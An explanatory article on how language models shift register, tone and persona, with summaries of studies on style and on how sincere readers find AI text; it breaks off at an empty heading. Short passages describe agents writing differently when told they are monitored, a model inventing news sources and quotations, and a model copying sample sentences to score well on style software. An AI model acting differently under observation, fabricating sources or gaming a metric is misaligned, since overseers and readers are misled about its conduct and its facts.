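# How language models adapt their tone to an audience, and how sincere readers find the result

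## Register, persona prompts and sincerity

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Because its training text includes many kinds of writing, it can phrase the same message casually for one reader and formally for another. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT to make an email friendlier, and companies set up chatbots to talk like a salesperson or a helpful friend. Some researchers compare the model's text with human writing to see whether it matches the requested style. Others ask readers how the text comes across, especially whether the sender seems sincere and whether the message feels pushy.

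The two messages below are an invented illustration. Both recommend a train to someone with a morning meeting.

> I'd grab the 7:40. It gets in at 9:15, so you'll have loads of time before your meeting, and it's £12 cheaper than the 8:10. It's non-refundable, though.

> I recommend the 7:40 service. It arrives at 9:15, which leaves ample time before your meeting, and the fare is £12 lower than for the 8:10. This ticket is non-refundable.

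The two versions give the same train, arrival time, saving and catch, but they differ in *register*, a variety of language used in a particular situation, such as conversation, news or academic prose. Contractions and "loads of" are typical of conversation, while "ample" and "please note" are typical of business letters. The linguist Douglas Biber developed a method of describing registers by how often certain grammatical features occur. *Tone* is the attitude a text conveys towards its reader or subject, such as warm, neutral or urgent. It barely differs between the two versions, but it can change while the register stays the same. "Grab the 7:40 now, before it sells out!" is still conversational, but it is urgent. "I would urge you to reserve the 7:40 service without delay" is also urgent, but in the register of a business letter.

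The urgent casual version also adds a factual claim, that the train may sell out. If the train is half empty, the change of tone has introduced a falsehood. A breezy rewrite that drops the line about refunds similarly misleads by omission. So when readers prefer one version of a message to another, it matters a lot whether both versions state the same facts.

### How a model comes to have a style

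During pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. To do that well, it has to learn the conventions of each kind of writing, since a page that begins as a legal notice usually continues as one. Developers then train the model on example replies and ratings of its answers until it writes in a helpful assistant's voice by default. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Persona Unlearning* that this later training does not erase the other styles, and a prompt can still bring them out.

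They write a model's behaviour as π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x, c), the probability of a response y given a user's question x and a system prompt c, a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. The θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Asking for a friendlier style changes c but not θ. Because the model's behaviour is a probability distribution, two answers to an identical prompt will usually differ too, so one pair of sample texts is weak evidence about what a tone setting does.

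In one experiment, Li and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, and trained it to stop giving a set of impolite answers that it had produced under instruction. With one of the procedures they tried, a score for how much of the original wording the model could still reproduce fell from 0.219 to 0.042, but the model stayed almost as rude in different sentences. An *LLM judge*, a language model that rates text in place of human raters, scored its rudeness at about 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 4 before the training and about 3.7 afterwards. This is one small model and one trait, but the result suggests that a style is a general way of answering that memorised phrases alone do not explain.

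### Five means of control

A *persona prompt* is an instruction that gives a model a speaker persona or a reader persona. The *speaker persona* is the character in whose voice the model writes, as in "You are a station clerk with twenty years behind the counter." The *reader persona* is the person or group the model writes for, as in "Explain this to a student on a first trip abroad." Neither instruction specifies wording, so the model relies on what its training text associates with station clerks or students. Those associations may include more than vocabulary. A salesperson persona can bring eagerness to sell, and a reader persona can bring a stereotype of the reader. Li and colleagues treat a persona as a pattern that can alter a model's recommendations and refusals as well as its phrasing. They distinguish the pattern from the prompt that requests it, which is useful because a prompt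 for warm text may not produce it.

A direct style instruction names the wanted features, such as short sentences and no jargon. It leaves less to association, but the user has to know which features make up the style. A user who doesn't know them can instead supply sample texts, such as a few old emails, for the model to imitate. All of these methods work through the prompt. Further training instead adjusts the model's weights using many texts in the target style, so that the style persists without any instruction. It costs more and is harder to undo. In practice people mix the methods, and when an experiment combines a persona with a list of style rules, it is hard to tell which of them produced the result.

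### Tone settings in the main assistants

By late 2026 users could apply most of these methods through menus and text boxes. For ChatGPT, OpenAI lists a default style and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The chosen style applies to conversation, but if the user asks for an email draft, ChatGPT is supposed to follow the request and its context instead. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a second set of menus that lets users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists.

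OpenAI says that a personality only guides how ChatGPT communicates, but in the company's sample answers the advice changes too. Asked for quick advice before a big presentation, the Efficient version recommends choosing one core message and repeating it, while the Friendly version recommends two slow breaths and eye contact with someone friendly. In the samples for the warmth setting, which are about job interviews, the cooler answer includes researching the company and confirming the logistics, and the warmer answer leaves both out. OpenAI picked these examples for a help page, and some of the difference may be the ordinary variation between any two answers. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a tone setting changes only tone.

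Gmail's "Help me write" feature has buttons labelled Formalize, Friendly and Shorten. Users can now also revise a draft with instructions in their own words, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026). For better drafts, Google recommends naming the person or group who will read the email and adding a word like "formal" or "casual", which amounts to a reader persona plus a direct instruction. Google says Gmail's suggested replies match the tone and style of the user's past emails, which serve as sample texts. Since September 2026, users have also been able to save instructions on style and tone that apply in Gmail, Drive, Chat, Slides and Sheets as well as Docs, according to Google's *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026).

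Anthropic's *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style* announced Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets for its assistant Claude, along with custom styles that Claude could generate from a user's writing samples. Anthropic has since set out to remove the presets. According to its *Styles are moving to skills*, custom styles will become "skills", which users call up with a typed command, and users can also describe the tone they want in their general instructions. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, also accepts free-text instructions. Microsoft's Copilot had an experimental personality called Real Talk, which arrived in January 2026 and was gone by early March (Windows Latest, 2026).

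People may not want to choose a tone at all. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, which discusses ChatGPT, Simo cites user research in which most people wanted a single assistant that adapts to the conversation, being more empathetic about health or relationships and more direct in search.

### Audience design

Human speakers make such adjustments all the time. The best-known explanation comes from the linguist Allan Bell, who argued in *Language style as audience design* (1984) that style is essentially a speaker's response to an audience. The person addressed has the largest effect. Other people present have a smaller effect, whether they are part of the conversation (Bell's "auditors") or merely within earshot ("overhearers"). Topic and setting matter because speakers associate them with particular kinds of listener.

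Bell was arguing against William Labov, the founder of the quantitative study of speech styles, who had proposed that people speak more formally the more attention they pay to their own speech. The main evidence for that view was an experiment by the psychologist George Mahl, who played noise through headphones so that speakers could not hear themselves. Mahl also had them face the interviewer or turn away. Bell re-examined one speaker's figures for the "th" in words like "thing". Turning away from the interviewer cut the standard pronunciation by 24 percentage points without the noise and by 9 with it. The noise had no consistent effect, lowering the figure by 10 points when the speaker faced the interviewer and raising it by 5 when the speaker turned away. For the "th" in words like "them", however, the noise had a larger effect than turning away (13 points against 4). The evidence is therefore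 mixed, and it comes from a single speaker.

His radio recordings are better evidence. Some New Zealand newsreaders alternated during the day between two stations that shared a studio, and they read the news in a consistently different style for each. The listeners changed with every switch, but it is hard to believe that the newsreaders' attention to their own speech rose and fell each time too.

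Bell also argued that speakers draw their styles from differences between social groups, and that one person's shifts normally cover a smaller range than the gap between the groups. A model also takes its styles from differences between groups of writers, but nothing obvious keeps its shifts within that smaller range, so they may well exceed it. Bell used the term "referee design" for cases where a speaker shifts away from the listener's way of talking and towards that of an absent group, which he found especially common in mass communication. A chatbot can come close to this when it uses the slang of a community the user doesn't belong to.

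There is some direct evidence that describing the audience changes a model's writing. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates about whether AI has consciousness, each among four agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Between conditions they changed only a notice in the system prompt about who was observing, and the notices did not ask for any particular style. The agents wrote longer messages, averaging 1,239 characters, when the notice said that university researchers were the audience but that no one was monitoring the debate. When the notice said that people were monitoring and evaluating the debate, vocabulary became 24 to 25 per cent more varied from the first round to the last, compared with 17.7 per cent with the passive audience. Variety was measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. That ratio tends to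 fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so message length may account for part of the vocabulary result. The effect on length is statistically much stronger and safer to rely on.

### What sincerity is, and what studies can measure

Philosophers of language define sincerity by the relation between what people say and what they believe or feel. In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle gave each kind of utterance a "sincerity condition". To advise someone sincerely, a speaker must believe that the advised action will benefit the hearer. Sincere thanks require gratitude, and sincere congratulations require pleasure at the other person's good news. Someone who feels no gratitude can still thank a host, but the thanks are insincere.

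Sincerity in this sense is independent of truth. A friend who misreads the timetable can sincerely recommend the wrong train, and a ticket seller on commission can recommend the right one without caring whether it suits the passenger. The social theorist Jürgen Habermas, on whom Covas and Hidalgo Toledo draw, also treated the claim to be sincere as separate from the claim to be speaking the truth.

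When a language model writes a message, it is hard to say whose beliefs and feelings determine whether the message is sincere. If a manager sends an employee a note that a model drafted, the manager's are the natural ones to consider, and the note may be perfectly sincere if the manager read it and meant it. If a company's chatbot recommends a product, the beliefs and feelings that count could be the company's or the model's. Whether models have beliefs is disputed, and whether they have feelings is more doubtful still. The casual train message opens with "Honestly, I'd grab the 7:40." If a model wrote that, its "I" refers to something that will never take a train, and "honestly" may not express any belief or feeling.

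Experiments on readers measure *perceived sincerity*, how far a reader believes that a message expresses what its sender thinks or feels, so they do not have to settle whether the sender is sincere. Participants read a text, sometimes with a note about who or what wrote it, and rate how sincere it seems. A change in wording alone can raise the rating, and ChatGPT already has a setting for this. OpenAI describes the higher warmth setting with the instruction "Sound more sincere and kind". Information about the author can also affect the rating. Readers may rate the same message as less sincere when they learn that AI wrote it, a drop known as the disclosure penalty.

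### Recognising persuasion and resisting it

A recommendation also raises the question of what the sender stands to gain. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), by the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, is the standard account of how people deal with this question. It proposes that people respond to a sales pitch using three bodies of knowledge: what they know about the topic, what they know about the persuader, and what they have learned about persuasion and its tactics. Knowledge of tactics can change the meaning of a message. For example, a customer who takes a shop assistant's compliment as a pleasantry will hear it as a tactic once they suspect it is meant to sell a coat.

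In the model, people use this knowledge to pursue their own goals, and resistance is only one way to do that. A traveller may know that the ticket seller earns a commission and still welcome the advice.

Psychological reactance is the more heated response. Jack Brehm, who set out the theory in 1966, held that people who feel their freedom to choose is threatened become motivated to restore it. They may do the opposite of what the message urges, come to like the discouraged option better, or turn against the person applying the pressure. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters more to them and when the threat is greater. "You must book this train today" is more likely to provoke it than "the 7:40 is cheaper." Even someone with no commercial motive, such as a bossy friend, can set it off.

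Neither theory clearly predicts how readers will respond to casual writing. A chatty recommendation may read like a tip from a friend, which gives readers less reason to think about persuasion and makes the message feel less pushy. Or readers may find it odd that a company's software addresses them so familiarly, and take the chattiness itself for a sales technique. The response probably depends on who appears to be speaking and what readers know about that speaker's interests, and researchers can find out only by experiment.

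### Four outcomes to keep apart

Studies of tone measure at least four things that are easy to confuse. Questionnaires measure perceived sincerity and *perceived pressure*, which is how strongly a reader feels pushed towards a choice. Measuring accuracy requires checking the text against the facts, in this case a timetable. Behaviour is what people do afterwards, such as buying the ticket.

Ratings of sincerity and pressure, the reader's behaviour, and the accuracy of the message can each vary independently. Suppose a traveller rates the casual message as sincere and relaxed and books the 7:40 because of it, but the message gave the wrong arrival time and the train arrives at 9:50. Another traveller may find the formal message stiff, rate it poorly on every questionnaire item, and book the train anyway because it is cheaper. *Reliance* here therefore means acting on a model's suggestion,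 not saying that one trusts it. Marketing studies often ask people whether they intend to buy, but the answers are still self-reports.

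## Five kinds of English text compared with human writing

A model asked for casual text can produce formal prose with a few contractions added. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, used Biber's method of counting grammatical features to test seven models in five registers: conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news. Anyone can download the models, which have 8 to 70 billion weights. Two are from each of the Llama (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) and Gemma (Google) families, and the seventh is Apertus, a fully open model from Switzerland.

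### Prompts that describe a situation

Earlier comparisons usually gave the model a passage to continue. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive chunks of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts. They gave six models the first chunk, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second chunk. This keeps the topic and the author constant. But a model continuing a news report doesn't have to produce the style unaided, because the prompt already contains 500 words of it.

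Nieth and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model can infer the register from a description of the situation, so their basic prompts contain facts about the human text but none of the text itself. This is closer to what happens when someone types "write a friendly email to my landlord".

| Register | Human texts | What the prompt supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of recorded British conversations | The speakers' ages, jobs, dialects and relationship, plus the place and topics |
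| Academic | Introductions to computational linguistics papers | Title and abstract |
| How-to | wikiHow articles | Title and headline |
| Stories | Fiction posted on a Reddit writing forum | The story idea that another user had posted |
| News | BBC articles | A one-sentence summary |

Each generated text had its own prompt, based on one human text, so the two collections cover the same topics. The human texts all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so none of them contain its output. The prompts for four of the five kinds of text also include a speaker persona, such as a writer for a British newspaper. None of the prompts include a reader persona, so the model has to guess the audience from the kind of text.

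### Biber's 67 features

Nieth and colleagues turned each text into 67 numbers, using a list that Biber published in 1988. Most of the numbers are frequencies of features such as:

- Contractions, such as "don't" and "it's".
- Private verbs, which report thoughts and feelings, such as "think" and "believe".
- Nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness".
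- Present participial clauses, as in GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring".

Biber had found that some of these features tend to rise and fall together across registers, and he grouped them into six dimensions. The most useful one here runs from "involved" to "informational". Private verbs, contractions, the present tense and the pronouns "I" and "you" move a text towards the involved end. Nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives placed before nouns move it towards the informational end. A casual message with the phrase "you'll have loads of time" is more involved than one with "ample time before your meeting".

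### Measuring the distance between two collections

Comparing averages feature by feature would give 67 separate answers and would miss how features combine. Nieth and colleagues instead used the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a single number for how far apart two collections are. They calculated its square:

MMD²(X, Y) = (1/m²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) − (2/mn) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>) + (1/n²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> k(y<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)

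X is the collection of m human texts and Y the collection of n model texts, with 600 texts on each side in the study. Each x<sub>i</sub> or y<sub>j</sub> is one text's list of feature values. The function k gives the similarity of two texts, from 1 when their feature values are identical down towards 0 when they are very different:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of values, and σ, the bandwidth, controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The formula adds the average similarity among the human texts to the average similarity among the model texts, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If the model's texts follow the same pattern as the human ones, these terms roughly cancel.

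A toy version has one feature, contractions per 100 words, and four texts. The two human texts have 4 and 6 contractions, and the two model texts have 0 and 2. The six pairwise distances are 2, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6. A common rule sets σ to the median distance, which is 3 here. Texts that differ by two contractions then have a similarity of exp(−4/18) = 0.80. The similarity is 0.41 for a difference of four and 0.14 for a difference of six.

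- Among the human texts, each text has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the pair counts twice, once in each order. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.90.
- Among the model texts the gap is also two contractions, so the average is again 0.90.
- Between the groups the differences are 4, 2, 6 and 4, so the average is (0.41 + 0.80 + 0.14 + 0.41) / 4 = 0.44.

MMD² is therefore 0.90 − 2 × 0.44 + 0.90 = 0.92. If both model texts instead had 5 contractions, the two averages would match exactly, so comparing averages would show no difference. MMD² with the same σ would still be about 0.008, because the model texts lack the spread of the human ones.

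For the real calculation, Nieth and colleagues first put all 67 features on a common scale, so that frequent features such as nouns would not outweigh rare ones. They fixed σ separately for each register. Distances can therefore be compared between models within a register, but comparing them between registers requires a reference point.

Any two samples of human text differ somewhat by chance, so the distance between a model's text and human text is compared with the distance between two human samples. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate sets of human texts from the same register and measured the distance between them as MMD². The upper end of the 95 per cent range was about 0.0025 in every register. If a model's distance is well above that, it is unlikely to be due to chance in which texts were picked.

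### Results by register

In every register, every model was further from the human texts than that limit, so much further that the human range is too narrow to see on the study's charts. The Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. The ranking did not follow model size, since the two Qwen models have 8 and 32 billion weights, while Apertus and the larger Llama have 70 billion.

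Relative to the human baseline, the models differed from human writing much more in conversation than in how-to articles. As a check, Nieth and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate human from model text using only the 67 features. It was right 98.8 per cent of the time for conversation and 92.0 per cent for how-to articles, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Some of the gap in conversation may come from the task. The human texts are transcripts of people talking, while the prompt told the models to "write" a conversation. People asked to write a dialogue from the same notes would probably also produce something tidier than real talk, but the study didn't test this. The result is good evidence that these models don't reproduce recorded speech from a description, but weaker evidence about casual emails or chat messages, which people type rather than speak.

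Nieth and colleagues also added one, two or three human texts to the prompt, from the same register but on other topics. This tended to help, but usually only a little, and no model got within the human range. The smaller Llama improved a lot in stories and news, where it had started far from the human texts. In conversation it did better with one sample than with two or three.

To test whether the prompt's wording mattered, they wrote four more versions of the conversation prompt, changing the order, tone and phrasing of the instructions. The distances changed somewhat, especially for the smaller models, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. The correlation between any two versions was at least 0.985. They did not repeat this test for the other four registers. The instructions also had much the same meaning in every version, so the test provides little evidence about whether detailed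 style rules would bring a model closer to human writing.

In four of the five registers, the model texts generally varied less than the human ones, although two models varied as much as people did in academic introductions. In conversation, the model texts varied more than the human ones.

### What gives model text away

The models used longer words than people did in all five registers. They also used more nominalisations, more present participial clauses, more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs, with a few exceptions in stories. One story prompt is about how a Jeep ended up in a rooftop office. In the excerpt the study prints, the human writer's opening, about a roommate's leftover pizza, has two adjectives before nouns and no nominalisations. The excerpt from the smaller Gemma, whose narrator's brain is "normally a finely tuned engine of legal arguments", has ten such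 adjectives and two nominalisations.

In conversation, all seven models were less involved than the human speakers and used more nouns. They also used more constructions like "the platform from which it leaves", where most speakers would say "the platform it leaves from". The models' academic introductions had more split infinitives ("to significantly improve") and joined phrases ("clear and concise") than the human ones, but fewer ordinary nouns. Their news articles generally had more sentences that begin with a "that" clause, such as "That the train was late surprised nobody."

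People also use long words and nominalisations in academic introductions, so the models differ there only in using more of them. Those words are out of place in a chat between friends, which may partly explain why the models did so badly at conversation. How-to articles by people also scored higher than the models' on a dimension that Biber called "overt expression of persuasion". That dimension counts grammatical features such as "must", "will" and "if" clauses, and does not measure how much pressure readers feel.

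Reinhart and colleagues had found much the same pattern in models that were given a human passage. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did and nominalisations 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its texts. Because the two study designs produced similar results, the noun-heavy style is unlikely to come from one way of prompting.

A more likely cause is the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Reinhart and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 from before and after this training, and the earlier versions used most features at close to human rates. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, also used continuation prompts and found that the untuned version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human originals. Its average shift in style was comparable to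 the difference between the two halves of a human text. A language model can therefore stay close to human style when it continues a passage and has not had assistant training. All seven of Nieth's models had this training, because models without it tend not to follow instructions.

The system prompt also affects style. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 once with a short request to continue the text and once with the long system prompt that had defined ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short one. A prompt can therefore change these features considerably, though not necessarily towards human writing.

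The same drift appears when a model edits someone else's text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and 33 per cent more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, while people revising essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5 per cent. A model asked to lightly polish a personal note may therefore make it less personal.

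None of these figures measures what readers notice. Nieth and colleagues expect text that breaks the patterns of its register to seem unnatural, but they did not test this with readers. They also note that the model closest to human grammar may not be the most fluent or accurate. A reader might well prefer the tidier text, or read the extra adjectives as warmth.

### Newer models

The models in Nieth's study came out in 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Two recent studies of stronger models suggest that the gap has not simply closed, though they measure different things.

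*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) covers 14 models in chat, coding and essays. Most frontier models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects (as in "the results challenge this view") than people did. The study also paraphrased each answer by machine-translating it into Japanese and back. Almost all the frontier and near-frontier models used more unusual word pairs than the paraphrases did. The effect was small or absent in the older Llama models and an untuned version of the open model Olmo.

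In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed who or what had written a text and explained each guess. The paper used these explanations to build a profile of each company's texts. In these profiles, GPT texts hedge and rely on aphorisms, Claude texts have dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini texts pile up adjectives and intensifiers. The profiles rest on the models' stated reasons, which may not be what drove their guesses, so they don't replace counting features. The Gemini profile also includes invented sources and quotations in news articles. Real news stories name many sources, so a model can make its text look more like news by inventing some, but this makes the text less accurate.

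### Imitating one person's writing

Users often want text that sounds like their own writing, which is more specific than matching a register, and the usual method is to give the model samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 400 ordinary writers of news, email, Reddit posts and blogs. Each model received a summary of a real text, either alone or with five other texts by the same writer, and was told to write the piece in that writer's style. A program trained on human writing then classified whether the model's version and the original had the same author. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's texts that were classified as having the same author as the original.

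| Samples in the prompt | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 85 | 57 | 8 |
| Five | 95 | 96 | 64 | 19 |

The high scores for news and email overstate how well the model imitates writers, because most texts passed even when it had seen nothing by the writer. The two versions share their content, and the program probably counted some of that overlap as a sign of shared authorship. The gain from adding samples of the writer's work is a better measure. It was 11 percentage points for email and blogs, 7 for Reddit and 2 for news, though imitation of blog writers remained poor. Going from two samples to as many as ten made little difference.

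Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the results worse. A second program predicted who wrote each email. The right person was among its top five guesses 69 per cent of the time with random samples, but this fell to 36 per cent, averaged over three models, with samples on the same topic. Wang and colleagues suspect that a narrow set of samples shows too little of the writer's range.

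A model can also copy content from a style sample into the new text. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, had small Llama models describe a sample in terms of Biber's framework before rewriting another text to match its style. This preserved the original text's meaning much better than existing prompts did, and matched the sample's style as well or better.

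In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had newer models, available around January 2026, imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person and asked for a new one about a different kind of product. They scored the results with software that places texts by the same author close together. On average, two reviews were 0.197 apart if the same person wrote both and 0.371 apart if different people did. An imitation counted as successful if it was within 0.265 of the reviews it was based on.

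Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. A longer prompt with advice on rhythm, vocabulary and tone made little difference for most models but made Grok's imitations clearly worse.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the short prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, and 690 still did with the longer prompt, which forbade copying. Claude Opus had 11 matches with the short prompt and 17 with the longer one. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the reviewers' own texts with each other, they found only 58 exact matches. A model can thus score higher on software that measures closeness of style by copying the writer's sentences. Copying is risky in a product review because a sentence about one product may be false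 of another.

The test also somewhat favored the models. Gupta and Ishihara had picked the 100 reviewers for writing consistently, and even within that group, the most consistent writers were the easiest for five of the six models to imitate. On the other hand, forensic software is harder to fool than most people. Neither this study nor the one by Wang and colleagues used human judges, and Gupta and Ishihara warn that even a poor imitation may fool a recipient who isn't looking closely.

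## Personality, role and style prompts in chat and sales dialogues

The prompt for a sales chatbot often sets a job, a personality and a way of speaking at once. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) separated the three by generating dialogues with every combination of them.

### Fifty-four kinds of speaker

The prompts described personality using the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and reliable), extraversion, agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and other negative emotions). Five of the six personality settings each used a list of adjectives to raise only one trait, and the sixth mentioned no trait. The roles were a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop and a customer in the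 same shop. The expressive style was emotional, rational or unspecified.

The prompt for an extraverted salesperson with the emotional style has five parts:

- Role: the model sells home appliances at a large electronics shop.
- Personality: "You are active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative."
- Partner: a customer who has come in to buy a microwave oven.
- Style: the model should make its expressions "as emotional as possible" when speaking to the customer.
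- Length: no reply may exceed 40 words.

Changing "emotional" to "rational" in the prompt gives the rational version, and dropping the adjectives gives a salesperson with no set personality. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 ten-turn dialogues for each of the 54 combinations, for a total of 1,080 in English, and another 1,080 in Japanese. It played both speakers, but the second speaker had only a role.

Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the first speaker from 1 to 5 on each trait, with instructions to judge only what the speaker said and to give a 3 where the evidence was weak. The scores therefore estimate how a speaker comes across and don't show that GPT-5.2 has a personality.

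### Role against personality

Nagao and colleagues used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible causes. They reported each cause's share as omega squared (ω²), which is about 0 for a factor that explains nothing and 1 for a factor that explains everything:

ω² = (SS<sub>factor</sub> − df × MS<sub>error</sub>) / (SS<sub>total</sub> + MS<sub>error</sub>)

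SS<sub>total</sub> is the total variation, the sum of the scores' squared distances from the overall average. SS<sub>factor</sub> is the part associated with differences between the factor's settings, and df is the number of settings minus one. MS<sub>error</sub> is the ordinary variation among dialogues from the same prompt. The formula subtracts some of it because even a factor with no effect will produce small differences by chance.

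The test for openness used 120 dialogues with no style instruction, 20 for each combination of two personality settings (no trait or high openness) and three roles. In units of MS<sub>error</sub>, the published results imply a total variation of 599.8, of which role accounts for 256.8 and personality for 153.8. This gives an ω² of (256.8 − 2) / 600.8 = 0.424 for role and (153.8 − 1) / 600.8 = 0.254 for personality.

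| Trait scored | Personality prompt | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.254 | 0.424 | 0.122 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| Extraversion | 0.291 | 0.245 | 0.000 |
| Agreeableness | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.019 |
| Neuroticism | 0.926 | 0.031 | 0.009 |

The interaction is the variation that comes from the personality prompt having different effects in different roles. For conscientiousness, it was the largest of the three sources of variation, so asking for an organised speaker had a much larger effect in some roles than in others.

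The personality prompt accounted for nearly all the variation in neuroticism. Its adjectives include "anxious", "self-pitying" and "unstable", and an assistant model normally sounds calm, so the prompt could change the score a lot. The agreeableness prompt had little effect, probably because it calls for kindness and sympathy, which assistant training already supplies.

The share of variation a factor explains depends on what else varies in the experiment. Role explained more of the variation in openness than the personality prompt did when prompts did not specify a style, but the order reversed when Nagao and colleagues included all three expressive styles (0.305 for the personality prompt and 0.247 for role). This may be partly because the emotional style made customers with the openness prompt seem more open, which strengthened the prompt's average effect.

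### Why the salespeople sounded alike

Nagao and colleagues compared whole personalities by drawing a map in which speakers with similar average scores on the five traits appear close together. All the salespeople except the neurotic one formed a tight cluster, despite their different assigned personalities.

The task is the most likely explanation. A salesperson of any temperament has to find out what the customer needs and recommend a microwave, in no more than 40 words at a time. This leaves an imaginative salesperson less room than an imaginative chat partner to talk about something like painting. When no personality was set, both customers and salespeople scored higher on conscientiousness and lower on openness than chat partners did. This suggests that the sales task affects how both speakers talk, and Nagao and colleagues acknowledge that the task may account for part of the role effects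 they found.

The scoring may have contributed too. The shop dialogues given to Gemini labelled the speakers as a salesperson and a customer, while the chats used first names. Gemini's scores for the salespeople may partly reflect general associations with salespeople. Removing the labels would partly test this, though the talk of microwaves would still reveal the role.

A personality that is charming in open-ended chat may lose most of its charm when a developer moves it into a sales bot.

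### What the style instructions changed

The next table gives ω² for the main effects when all three factors varied.

| Trait scored | Personality prompt | Role | Expressive style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.305 | 0.247 | 0.040 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.408 |
| Extraversion | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.274 |
| Agreeableness | 0.117 | 0.073 | 0.402 |
| Neuroticism | 0.685 | 0.076 | 0.052 |

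The one-sentence style prompt affected how agreeable and conscientious the speaker seemed far more than the adjectives naming those traits did. In ordinary chat with no personality set, the emotional style made the speaker seem more agreeable but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. The rational style made the speaker seem more conscientious but less extraverted and less open.

Some of this is close to true by definition, because Gemini's scoring guide lists "structured responses" as a sign of conscientiousness and negative emotional expression as a sign of neuroticism. A speaker who follows the style instruction will therefore tend to get the matching score.

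The sample dialogues differ more than the scores do. In the emotional sample, Alice answers a friendly opening question by saying that she feels overwhelmed and lonely. By the fourth turn, the other speaker, Mary, is asking about self-harm and mentioning a crisis line. Nothing in the prompt described Alice as troubled. In the rational sample, Alice helps Mary plan Monday's work and suggests ranking tasks by deadline plus impact, divided by effort. The style instructions differ by one word, but the dialogues differ in topic and in which speaker helps the other. These are only two of 1,080 samples, and ordinary variation accounts for some of the contrast. Still, a model told to sound emotional may invent something to be emotional about, and a customer could mistake that for a sincere report of feeling.

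The effects also depended on the role. When the prompt asked for a conscientious speaker, adding the emotional style lowered the conscientiousness score in chat but not in the shop. The Japanese results were broadly similar, with typical differences of 0.30 to 0.50 points on the five-point scale. But the emotional chat partner seemed noticeably less unstable in Japanese than in English.

### Two judges and no people

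No human raters took part. As a check, a second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, also scored the English dialogues. Across individual dialogues, the correlation between the two models' scores was 0.903 for neuroticism, 0.819 for extraversion, 0.770 for conscientiousness and 0.759 for openness, but only 0.504 for agreeableness, where one model's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in the other's.

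The two judges agreed more closely on averages. Across the 54 combinations, their average agreeableness scores typically differed by about 0.30 points, one of the smallest gaps for any trait. Both results make sense if most speakers scored about equally high on agreeableness, because small disagreements would then change the ranking. The average shift towards agreeableness under the emotional style is therefore more trustworthy than any single dialogue's score.

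Unfortunately, the judges agreed least on agreeableness, which is also the trait closest to warmth. Even when two language models agree, they may be making the same mistake about what sounds kind, and their ratings can't show how people react to a warm assistant or whether a shopper feels pressured.

### New wording and new models

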